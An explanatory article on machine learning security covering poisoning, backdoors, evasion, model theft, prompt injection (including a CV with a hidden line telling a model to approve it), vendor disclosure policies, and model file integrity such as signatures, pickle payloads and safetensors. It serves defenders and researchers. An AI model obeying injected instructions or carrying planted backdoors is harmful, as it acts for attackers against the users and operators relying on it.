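# Security of Machine Learning Systems: Model Integrity, Robustness and Predictive Quality

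## Machine learning models and the usual means of protecting computer systems

Machine learning is a way of building software that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. The weights then determine how the model responds to new inputs. Such models filter mail, recognise faces, steer vehicles and answer questions in ordinary language.

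The security of machine learning concerns what happens when somebody wants a model to fail or do harm, and what its owner can do about it. An attacker may target the computers that run the model, as with any software. An attacker may also manipulate the data the model learns from, or the inputs it receives, without breaking into those computers. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, treats these newer attacks as an addition to the familiar ones.

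### Training, weights and deployment

Take a model that sorts email attachments into malicious and harmless. Its makers start with a large set of files, each with a label. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, use almost the same example and write the model as a function h_θ(x). Here x is the input, usually a list of measurable features of the file, and θ stands for the weights. During training an algorithm changes θ so as to shrink the average error over the n labelled examples:

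average error = (1/n) × Σ loss(h_θ(x_i), y_i)

The label y_i is the correct answer for file x_i, and the loss measures how far the model's answer is from it. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set of labelled files that they kept out of training, to learn how well the model does on new files.

Deployment means putting the model into use. The weights normally stay fixed after that, and the model computes h_θ(x) for each new file. The result is typically a probability for each class, and the operator chooses how high the probability of "malicious" must be before the filter blocks a file. Some systems keep updating their weights as new data arrive, so an attacker can gradually alter the model by sending inputs chosen for that purpose.

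Machine learning relies on the assumption that inputs in use will statistically resemble the training examples. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to someone violating this assumption, either in the training data or later. They also point out that training reduces only the average error. A model can therefore score very well on its test set and still be badly wrong about rare kinds of input, which an attacker can search for.

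Suppose a company runs such a filter on 100,000 attachments a day, 1,000 of them malicious. Suppose also that the filter catches 98% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,475 | 98,525 | 100,000 |

The filter misses 20 malicious files each day and raises 1,475 alarms, of which 980 (66%) are correct. About a third of the alarms are for harmless files, even though the filter flags only one harmless file in 200, because harmless files outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1.

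The filter is a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of answers. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adding it to the text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical course of training. The developer first trains the model on a vast quantity of internet text, then on a smaller set of good answers, and finally on human comparisons between answers, so that the model produces more of what people prefer. Different organisations often carry out different steps. A firm that builds a mail assistant will probably adapt another company's general model, and it inherits whatever that company, or anyone further upstream, put into it.

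Language models also differ from the attachment filter in what they receive as input and how their output is used. A deployed model may receive the developer's standing instructions, a user's question and several retrieved documents as a single run of text. The filter by itself can do no worse than mislabel a file, but if a language model works as an agent, meaning that other software acts on its output, a bad output can cause that software to send an email or run a command.

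### Where an attacker can act

The openings lie at the training data, the model file and the input.

*Poisoning* means adding or altering training data to change what the model learns. An attacker need not break into a system to do this, because many developers collect their data from the public. Carnegie Mellon's *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter, describes a case similar to the attachment filter. In 2015 an anti-virus company that gathered virus samples through a web portal accused a competitor of uploading harmless files as viruses to make the company's product raise false alarms. Language models are difficult to protect partly because they need so much training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens of training text, which is more than any team could read.

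A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might train the filter to pass any file whose metadata contains a certain string and to treat all other files normally. Attackers can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or tampering directly with the model file. They can also publish a doctored model and wait for others to download it, which doesn't require breaking into a system.

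*Evasion* means altering a model's input so that the model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A malicious attachment with padding added is still malicious, but the filter may now let it through. The practice is older than the term. Spammers have misspelled telltale words since the early days of spam filters, according to Carnegie Mellon's chapter.

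In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an attachment, and the model follows them. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

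Computer security has its own established list of goals. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) gives the definitions that US law uses:

- Confidentiality is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", which includes protecting personal privacy and proprietary information.
- Integrity is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction".
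- Availability is "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information".

Agencies then rate how bad a loss of each would be: low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one. A mail system might get a different rating for each, because a leak of everyone's correspondence could be catastrophic, while an hour without email is usually a nuisance.

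These goals also apply to models, but their definitions have to be broadened somewhat. Papernot and colleagues count anything that induces outputs of the attacker's choosing as an attack on integrity. By that definition, an attachment that evades the filter violates the filter's integrity. The 2004 definition does not obviously cover this case, since the weights, the code and the stored mail are all unaltered. Carnegie Mellon's chapter also broadens availability to include attacks that make a model too inaccurate to be useful, even if the service answers every request on time.

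Confidentiality covers the theft of models and the leakage of training data. An attacker can copy the weights, work out details of a deployed model's design or weights from its replies to many queries (model extraction), or infer whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference). Vassilev and colleagues group such attacks under privacy. Whether the model's answers deserve trust is a separate question. If a thief copies the filter's weights, the filter still catches 980 malicious files a day. But a stolen copy lets an attacker practice fooling the original, so Carnegie Mellon's chapter suggests hiding the inner workings of a content-moderation model from the users whose posts it screens.

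### The main conventional controls

Organisations use a fairly settled set of measures to pursue the established goals. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), which sets out the requirements of a British certification scheme, lists five measures, shown in the first five rows below. Carnegie Mellon's chapter adds encryption and signing.

| Control | What it checks or enforces |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | Whether a connection has a permitted source, destination and protocol; unauthenticated connections from outside fail by default |
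| Secure configuration | Whether devices still have default passwords, unused accounts or unnecessary software |
| Security updates | Whether software has vendor support and current fixes; for critical and high-risk flaws the deadline is 14 days |
| User access control | Whether users are who they claim to be, and whether their accounts have permission for what they are trying to do |
| Malware protection | Whether a program is known malware or, under the stricter option, whether it is on a list of approved and signed applications |
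| Encryption | That only holders of the key can read data in storage or in transit |
| Signing | Which account created a piece of data |

Most applications also run format checks, which confirm that a file or request has the structure, type and size the program expects. These checks can fail. MIT's *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course on computer systems security, describes a flaw in Android, where apps arrive as ZIP archives. Android used one piece of code to verify an app's signature and another to unpack the app, and the two read the archive's list of files from different places. An attacker could build an archive that passed the check but unpacked to different contents.

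The attachment filter belongs under malware protection in this table, and NCSC lists malicious email attachments among the sources of malware. The filter's mistakes are therefore security failures. They can occur even when every other control works perfectly, because a malicious attachment arrives as ordinary mail over a permitted connection.

### Policies and threat models

MIT's course notes *What is Security?* (2023) define a system's security by what it must prevent and which attackers it must withstand. For a cash machine, the attacker might be someone who can insert a malformed card and type any PIN but cannot take a jackhammer to the casing. The goal might be that this person has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing for a customer. If either the goal or the assumed attacker changes, the same machine may no longer be secure.

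Carnegie Mellon's chapter defines a security requirement, or policy, as a statement of what must and must not happen, and stresses that it varies from project to project. The *threat model* describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

The security policy and the threat model both take some thought, even for the attachment filter. The filter lets through 20 malicious attachments a day, so it cannot by itself meet a policy of "No malicious attachment reaches an inbox." The company has to state a tolerable rate or add another safeguard behind the filter. According to Carnegie Mellon's chapter, many security properties cannot be achieved at the level of the model alone. The threat model might assume an outsider who can send any number of emails and find out which of them arrive, but who cannot log in to the mail server. If employees can report suspicious files with a button, and the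 reports feed the next round of training, then anyone with a company mailbox, or a stolen password to one, can influence the training data, and the threat model has to include them.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model and its training data, from black-box attacks, which assume little or none. Security engineers tend to assume a well-informed attacker. Kerckhoffs's principle, which the MIT notes adopt, is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and lacks only the secret keys. The counterpart in machine learning is the *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it.

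A system can enforce its policy exactly as specified and still fail its owner if the policy is inadequate. The MIT lecture gives the example of airlines that let business-class passengers change their tickets at any time without a fee. Some booking systems allowed this even after boarding, so a passenger could fly, move the ticket to the next flight, and fly again. Threat models also go out of date. MIT's login system, Kerberos, used 56-bit encryption keys from the mid-1980s, when it seemed safe to assume that no attacker could try all 2^56 of them (about 72 quadrillion), but doing so now costs around $100.

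A threat model also changes what counts as evidence. The 2023 notes contrast ordinary correctness, which concerns expected situations, with security, which concerns the worst case within the threat model. Turning a car stereo on and off 10,000 times is a fair test of whether it works, but it would not reveal the one specially crafted USB device that lets somebody take over the car. The filter's 98% measures ordinary correctness, because it is an average over one day's mail. Since the weights are fixed, the same file gets the same score every time. An attacker who finds a file that gets through can send it to every address in the company, and on that day the share of malicious attachments caught could be far below 98%.

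### Goals for the model itself

Three goals concern the model rather than the machines and accounts around it. *Model integrity* means that the deployed model is the one its owner intended, both in its file and in what it learned. This definition is narrower than that of Papernot and colleagues, because a wrong answer alone does not violate it. *Robustness* means that the model stays correct when somebody changes an input in any of a stated set of ways. *Predictive quality* is how accurate and well calibrated the model is on the inputs it receives in use. If the model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the files to which it gives a 90% chance of being malicious are malicious.

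The filter's base figures measure only the last of these, and only in part. The company can learn from the 980 catches and 495 false alarms how accurate the filter was on a particular day's mail, but not how many of the 980 would have got through with a little padding, or whether a string in the metadata would have let them all through.

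## How securing a model differs from securing networks, devices and applications

When a security team finds a vulnerability in ordinary software, it usually corrects the faulty code and sends out an update. If the company with the attachment filter learns that a little padding gets malicious files through, it has no faulty line to correct. The code that computes h_θ(x) works as written, the mail server has every update, and the attacker did not use anyone's password.

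People who think that models need a different kind of security tend to rely on some mix of six claims:

1. No complete specification says what the right output is.
2. An attacker can act through permitted, well-formed inputs from a valid account.
3. A fault lies across many weights at once, so it has no local patch.
4. Language models do not firmly separate instructions from data.
5. Most defences rest on experiments and lack the proofs that cryptography has.
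6. A failure raises no error message.

These claims all have some merit, but conventional systems share most of the properties to some extent, so the question is how much each property distinguishes models.

### Specifications

A login page should admit only people with the right password, so anyone who gets in without it has found a bug that the developers will not dispute. AI features rarely have such a clear rule. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a blog post about paying outside researchers to report flaws, points out that the specification may amount to "respond helpfully to user input". A researcher who gets an unhelpful response may have found something the model has always done. The same response may not occur on a second attempt, and the developers may not know how to prevent it.

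Every file the attachment filter checks is either malicious or harmless, but nobody has written a rule that determines which for every possible file. The company therefore needs a model, which learns from files that people have labelled. Those examples cover only some of the files the filter could receive.

Ordinary software rarely has a complete specification either, as the case of the airlines' reusable business-class tickets shows. The owner of an AI system can still specify a good deal about its consequences without defining a good answer. For example, "No customer ever sees another customer's records" is a testable requirement for a chatbot. The claim that AI lacks a complete specification is therefore right about a model's answers, but much weaker about the system that uses them.

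### Permitted inputs

Siva Kumar, O’Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, list eleven deliberate attacks and mark whether each one violates the traditional notion of access or authorisation. They answer "no" for seven:

- altering a query to get a desired response
- poisoning the training data
- recovering private features of the training data through queries (model inversion)
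- working out whether a record was in the training data
- stealing a model through queries
- repurposing a model for a task its maker never intended
- making physical objects that fool a model, such as patterned glasses that defeat face recognition

In one case, researchers copied a credit-risk model on the commercial service BigML with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. They needed only the ability to query the model.

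Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) objects to this column of the taxonomy. In one example, noise added to an X-ray image makes a model report a healthy scan as abnormal, supposedly without the attacker needing any special privileges. The post replies that an attacker still has to get the altered image back into the hospital's image store, which requires write permission. Altering the image is also tampering, which security engineers have long counted as misuse. Whether an attack on a model breaks an access rule therefore depends on where the model's inputs come from. The attachment filter accepts files from anyone with an email account, while the X-ray model should receive images only from the hospital's own scanners.

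Both models and conventional software can be attacked through permitted inputs, but the usual remedies are harder to apply to models. SQL injection, for example, goes through a form that visitors are supposed to use. A web developer can usually specify which inputs the program should accept, or rewrite the program so that hostile ones do no harm. An attachment padded to fool a model is still a valid file, and many harmless files also contain unused bytes, so a company can't simply refuse padding.

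### Patching compared with retraining

The filter uses the same full set of weights to classify every file, padded or not. To correct the error, the company would add correctly labeled padded files to the training set and retrain the filter. Retraining could change the result for any file, so the company would have to repeat its tests, and it still would not know whether a different kind of padding gets through.

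Poisoning is worse because the company first has to find the bad examples. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) ask developers whether they could isolate the contaminated data and retrain, or go back to an earlier version of the model. If a malicious supplier did the training, Marshall and colleagues advise trusting neither the model nor any training data the supplier provided.

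In an older analysis, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine learning often fix only part of a vulnerability, and may be expensive or make the model perform worse. It also noted that many models adapt to individual users, so a flaw in one copy may not exist in another. CSET therefore expected much of the responsibility to move from vendors to users.

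Conventional security has unpatchable flaws as well. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on simulated attacks, largely from Carnegie Mellon, gives two examples. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. In both cases the industry blocks particular exploits, makes attacks harder and adds layers of defence, which is roughly what the owner of a model has to do. Sinha and colleagues still consider such flaws more typical of models than of conventional software. Most software vulnerabilities come from isolated mistakes that a small code change can correct, whereas researchers have studied adversarial examples for image classifiers for over a decade with little progress.

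Could a company simply keep finding attacks and retraining until none were left? Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this succeeds. They start with a fixed set of N possible attacks and three conditions:

- In each round of testing, every attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being discovered.
- The defender repairs each discovered attack before the next round.
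- Later updates never undo an earlier repair.

Any one attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. Adding up over all N attacks gives

P(some attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

Running ln(N/δ)/ε rounds, rounded up, is enough to reduce this probability to δ. The number of rounds depends much less on how many attacks there are than on how hard the best-hidden ones are to find. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of discovery per round, 991 rounds give at least 95% confidence that every attack has been repaired. A million attacks would require only 1,682 rounds for the same confidence, but if the chance of discovery is 0.01%, covering the original 1,000 attacks takes about 99,000.

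The result changes if new attacks keep appearing, for instance because the model accepts longer inputs. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender can then eventually repair each attack and still face a working attack at every moment.

This mathematics does not depend on weights and would apply equally to a web browser, but its conditions are not equally plausible for both. A corrected line of code normally stays corrected, and programmers can rerun an automatic test to check. Further training can weaken the protection that a language model gained from earlier training, and blocking one malicious prompt may leave paraphrases of it working.

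### Instructions and data

NIST's taxonomy compares prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that the same kind of fix is available.

SQL injection works when a website builds a database command by inserting a visitor's text directly into a command such as "find the customer called ___". If the visitor types a name followed by a second command, the database runs both. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed, so the database can only treat the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains, and the website doesn't need to recognise malicious text.

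Language models have no mechanism for separating instructions from data. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV instructing the model to approve it. The recruiter thinks of the request as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model doesn't separate the two when it predicts the next token.

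Developers can train a model to favour their own instructions, mark which passages are data, or scan for injection attempts. These measures make attacks harder, but David C describes them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction. He is particularly wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

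He suggests thinking of the model instead as a confused deputy, the established term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what their outputs can trigger.

Prompt injection may not become rare the way SQL injection did, because language models have no known equivalent of parameterised queries, which gave developers a complete fix once they adopted them. David C dates the peak of SQL injection to around 2010, more than a decade after it was first described, and credits its decline to better defaults and better approaches. He says there is a good chance that nobody will ever find an equivalent fix for language models. This is an unproven expert judgement, and a different model design could prove him wrong.

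This claim seems the strongest of the six, but also the narrowest. It does not apply to the attachment filter, which never follows instructions inside a file.

### Proofs and silent failures

A typical security proof in cryptography shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be intractable, whereas a defence for a model usually comes with a list of attacks it has withstood. Marshall and colleagues mention an exception, a method that issues a certificate for a given network and input, guaranteeing that no attack of the kind considered can push the error above a certain value. Majumdar and Chavan cite another that covers changes to a limited number of tokens, provided that an underlying filter recognises the unaltered harmful prompt.

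Cryptography, though, makes conventional security look more rigorous than it usually is. Like machine learning models, most operating systems, browsers and mail servers come without a proof that they are secure. They need regular security updates because researchers keep finding flaws in software that its makers had tested and thought sound.

A model can fail silently, and Marshall and colleagues ask developers how they would know if their outputs were wrong but caused no errors. The filter's 20 missed files look the same in the log as the 98,505 harmless files it lets through. Training can also go wrong without raising an error. In another of Microsoft's examples, a company trains a model on oil futures data from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into that website and changes the numbers, and the training run finishes normally. Attackers can also practise on a copy of the model on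 their own machines, so the owner may never see the failed attempts.

A successful attack on a model, like the theft of a customer database with a stolen password, doesn't trigger an error message, so defenders have to look for side effects. David C recommends logging a language model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed calls may reveal them. Confirming a suspected attack is harder. Investigators can ask an employee whether she logged in at three in the morning, but to confirm that a model's answer was wrong, they have to establish the right answer, which is difficult without a specification.

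### Microsoft's traditional parallels

Marshall and colleagues paired each of these attacks with a "traditional parallel" from ordinary computer security to help security engineers understand it. But Siva Kumar and colleagues, writing in the same month, wanted to show where such comparisons mislead. They had noticed that software developers and lawyers tended to describe machine learning failures as familiar attacks such as data theft.

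In the table, elevation of privilege means gaining rights that the owner never granted, and denial of service means making a service unusable.

| Attack | Microsoft's parallel | Where it holds | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification | Remote elevation of privilege | The attacker gets a result the owner meant to prevent | The attacker gains a wrong answer, not an account or lasting rights |
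| Random misclassification | Temporary denial of service | The answers are useless until the attack stops | The service still replies on time, so uptime checks show nothing |
| Targeted poisoning | A trojaned host on which the attacker persists | The effect outlasts the attacker's access | Reinstalling the machine doesn't help; the owner has to find the bad data and retrain |
| Model inversion | Targeted, covert information disclosure | Private data reach the attacker | The attacker reconstructs the data from answers, and no file leaves the building |
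| Model stealing | Read-only tampering or information disclosure (Microsoft adds a question mark) | The owner loses something valuable | The attacker rebuilds the model from permitted queries |
| Tampering with a published model | An app store unknowingly hosting malware | Almost entirely, since users download something an attacker has altered | The planted behaviour may sit in the weights, where malware scanners don't look |
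| Backdoor from a training supplier | A compromised update mechanism or certificate authority | The customer relied on a supplier who abused that trust | The model passes normal accuracy tests, and there is no readable source code to inspect |
| Exploiting supporting software | A compromised open-source component or a web server flaw | Entirely, because it is the same attack | Nowhere |

The parallel in the first row is the most doubtful. Microsoft justifies it by saying that the attacker "is now in control of your model", but the same document says that altering a query doesn't necessarily result in an access violation or elevation of privilege. For example, sneaking an attachment past a mail filter doesn't let an attacker read every mailbox or create new accounts, as administrator rights on the mail server would.

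The parallel fits today's agents better than it fit the classifiers of 2019. According to David C, the worst case of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If a mail assistant can forward messages, a successful injection gives an outsider that ability, which the company never granted.

Most of the parallels with securing networks, devices and applications apply to the harm a flaw causes but not to its repair, so they are more useful for deciding how urgent a problem is than for deciding what to do next. Microsoft rates targeted misclassification as critical and random misclassification one step lower, as important, regardless of how the flaw would be fixed. Microsoft (2023) later added three categories specific to AI to its existing severity scale. One of them, inference manipulation, covers flaws that let someone manipulate a model's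 responses without modifying the model. The company therefore kept its procedure for ranking flaws but stopped trying to fit every AI flaw into an old category.

### Weaknesses around the model

Marshall and colleagues wrote in 2019 that compromising the software beneath a model was still easier than attacking the learning itself. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes a similar situation. Individuals and small teams put model servers on the open internet without requiring a login. Strangers can then use the expensive processors, steal or poison the models, and in some cases run their own code on the machine. Other operators accidentally publish configuration files that contain the keys to their paid AI services.

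Tencent's report presents a scanner for such flaws, so the company has some reason to emphasise them. But the report also explains why ordinary scanners miss them. The software is too new to appear in established databases of known products, and its version numbers follow no standard pattern, so a scanner can't reliably tell whether a version is out of date. The report doesn't claim that the model itself is safe, and it lists prompt injection and the abuse of an agent's tools among the most severe risks, along with missing logins and leaked keys.

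Sinha and colleagues argue that flaws in a complex AI system are more likely to come from dependencies between the model and other software than from the model alone. This is a good reason to secure the servers first. But the model's own weaknesses still differ from ordinary ones, because a company with a perfectly secured mail server would still receive padded attachments.

### What vendors' disclosure policies cover

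Software companies often publish policies on how outside researchers can report vulnerabilities and which kinds the companies accept. Some also pay for valid reports through bug bounties. These policies show how companies classify flaws in models.

For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the policies of 264 AI vendors from the product lists of the market research firm Gartner. They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 of the vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among those 48, acceptance varied a lot by type of flaw. In the table, jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, and hallucination means a model stating falsehoods as fact.

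| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Vendors accept reports that describe a breach of a familiar security goal, but often decline reports that the model produced a bad answer. Their stated reasons match several of the six claims. Meta excludes problems that researchers "cannot consistently" reproduce. OpenAI says that model safety issues are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

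Piao and colleagues set out two readings. In the first, AI flaws fit existing policies, since a command that leaks customer data is a vulnerability whether it works by SQL injection or prompt injection. Rewards give this some support. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 use the same scale as for other flaws, nine pay more than for most comparable flaws and four pay less. In the second reading, AI flaws need their own terms, and the vendors most experienced in handling reports, such as Google and Microsoft, have written them.

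Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors hold the first view, because 82% have no terms specific to AI. This inference seems too quick, since 96 of these 216 vendors have no reporting channel for any kind of vulnerability, so their lack of AI terms isn't evidence of how they view AI flaws. The views of the other 120 are hard to infer. For example, the policy of Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, doesn't mention AI flaws, yet the company has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code of their choice.

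### What attackers use

There is less evidence about real attacks than about policies. Piao and colleagues also examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and linked about 320 incidents up to December 2024 to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents, system failures and limitations 25%, misinformation 15% and privacy breaches 11%. Model theft and adversarial examples, the subject of much of the research literature, together accounted for less than 10%.

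Attackers may be using these methods without it appearing in the database. Many of the recorded incidents had no attacker, since a model can give a biased or false answer without anyone's help. The database relies on news reports and public submissions, so it favours visible failures that make good stories. A successful evasion goes unnoticed, and companies may repair technical flaws quietly. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposes that defenders record potential weaknesses and possible misuse alongside incidents, which would fill some of the gap.

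Reports from bug hunters are more recent and more technical. According to tianpan.co, the bug bounty platform HackerOne said in 2025 that valid AI vulnerability reports had risen by 210% and prompt injection findings by 540%, while the number of programmes that accept AI reports had risen by 270%. If these second-hand figures cover the same period, valid reports per programme fell by about 16% and prompt injection findings per programme rose by about 73%. The figures reflect what researchers look for and find when they are paid, and criminals may well look for different things.

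Expert opinion has shifted on how often attacks on machine learning work outside the laboratory. An older CSET analysis described these attacks as brittle, with high failure rates, and more useful as warnings than as practical threats. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that researchers had demonstrated attacks under real-world conditions, and that the attacks' sophistication and impact were steadily growing.

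Most surveys have not examined whether a company should worry more about padded attachments or stolen passwords. In 2021 Microsoft reported that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems, but that small survey measured preparedness and predated the wide use of language models. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks by likely harm, but the cyberattack category covers people using AI to attack other systems.

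### A difference of kind or of degree

People who see a difference in kind between AI and ordinary software have called for separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and for separate bounty programmes with their own rules. Sinha and colleagues reject these proposals. They argue that even if AI and ordinary software differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers take the easiest route through the whole system, regardless of which part is a model. They add that a system built from secure components can still be insecure, and that the right controls can keep a system secure even when some of its components are not.

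This is a strong argument for testing the model and the software around it together, since an attacker may not care whether a weakness lies in the weights or in a configuration file. It is less convincing about repair, because whoever fixes the weakness needs to know where it is.

Securing a model seems to differ mostly in degree from securing networks, devices and applications. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, traces eleven types of attack on AI to losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the same harms that conventional security tries to prevent. Conventional systems also have hostile inputs that look legitimate, software that hasn't been proven secure, intrusions that nobody notices and occasional flaws that nobody can patch. A model tends to have all of these problems at once, and unpatchable flaws are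 normal in models.

A conventional security fix enforces a rule at a boundary. Developers have no complete rule for what a model should answer, and a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data where they could enforce one. These two differences come closer to being differences in kind than in degree. Developers can still enforce rules on some of the systems connected to the model. A company can't write a rule that identifies every malicious attachment, but it can use ordinary permissions to keep anything opened from an email out of the payroll system, even when its email filter is wrong.

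## Model integrity: whether the deployed file is the approved one

A company can also set a firm rule about which model its mail server may load. *File integrity* means that the stored or loaded weights and code are exactly those the owner approved. Suppose the company approves a new version of its attachment filter on Monday, and the mail server loads it on Friday. Somebody has probably copied the files from the training machine to a model registry (a website or internal server for downloading models), and from there to the mail server's disk. Anyone who can write to one of those places could change a few weights or replace the whole model. Encrypting the download doesn't prevent this, because it protects the files only while they are being transferred.

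Unlike most properties of a model, file integrity has an exact test: either the files match the approved ones or they don't.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. If the company records the hash on Monday and the mail server computes the same hash on Friday, the file has not changed.

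A model usually consists of many files, including weights, settings and code. The method in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* is to hash every file f_i and list the results in a manifest M:

M = [(path_1, H(f_1)), …, (path_n, H(f_n))]

The comparison is only as trustworthy as the recorded hash. If a registry displays the hash next to the download button, an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

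A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The person who approves the model keeps a private key secret and gives out the matching public key. A signing program combines the private key with the manifest to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can make a valid one. The recipient then repeats the hashing, as *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating model files, explains. For the mail server, the full check would go like this:

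1. Check the signature on the manifest, using a public key that did not come from the registry.
2. Compute the hash of every downloaded file and compare it with the manifest.
3. Load the model only if everything matches.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed these exact files, but that person might have stolen the key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training system gets a certificate that is tied to a developer's or program's identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a log, where the company can look for signatures it did not authorise.

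A signature also remains valid after the owner withdraws approval of the file. If the company withdraws version 6 of its filter because of a flaw, version 6 will still pass the signature check, so the server also needs a current list of approved versions.

A provenance record states where a model came from, including the general model it started from, the training data and the code that trained it. The record is good evidence only if someone has signed it and tied it to the model's hash. In a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, describe a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Under the proposal, each stage from the training data to the model's output would produce a signed statement that refers to the previous one.

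Even a signed record proves only what the signer claimed. In Microsoft's example of the altered oil futures data, an accurate record would list the correct website as the source, but the prices would still be false.

None of these checks shows that the approved model is sound. If the company approves a filter that misses half of all malicious files, or one with a backdoor planted during training, the hash, signature and provenance record can all still be correct.

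### Files that run code when loaded

PyTorch, one of the main machine learning libraries, relies on pickle, a general format for saving Python objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can include function calls. An attacker can therefore make a model file that runs a command on the computer as it loads, even though the weights themselves are only numbers. For this reason, the signature check has to come before loading.

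*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports that attackers have put malware in models on Hugging Face, the largest public registry. One model contained a reverse shell, a program that connects back to the attacker and accepts commands. Hugging Face removed that model within two days.

Formats that store only numbers remove this risk. Hugging Face developed one called safetensors in 2022 and made it the default the following year. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of how to arrange them, but no instructions for the loading program to run. An attacker can still change the numbers but can't use the format itself to run a command.

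Adoption of safetensors seems low for a default format. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that 6.6% of those released with weights used it. This figure counts every model equally, so it may not reflect adoption among the most downloaded models.

A safe weights file doesn't make the files around it safe. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes several other ways to run an attacker's code. Some models come with their own Python files, which the popular Transformers library will run if the developer sets `trust_remote_code` to true. Researchers have also triggered code through a malicious configuration file, without changing the weights. Other attacks use operations built into the model and take effect when it runs.

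Developers who have to use pickle files can restrict what the loading program accepts, for example with PyTorch's `weights_only` option. Scanners can also search files for suspicious instructions, but Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which disguised payloads got past them.

### Signing standards and their use

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out that the team that trains a general model is usually not the team that puts it into production. The production team can check the training team's signature only if both use the same format. In June 2025, OpenSSF formalised such a format, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

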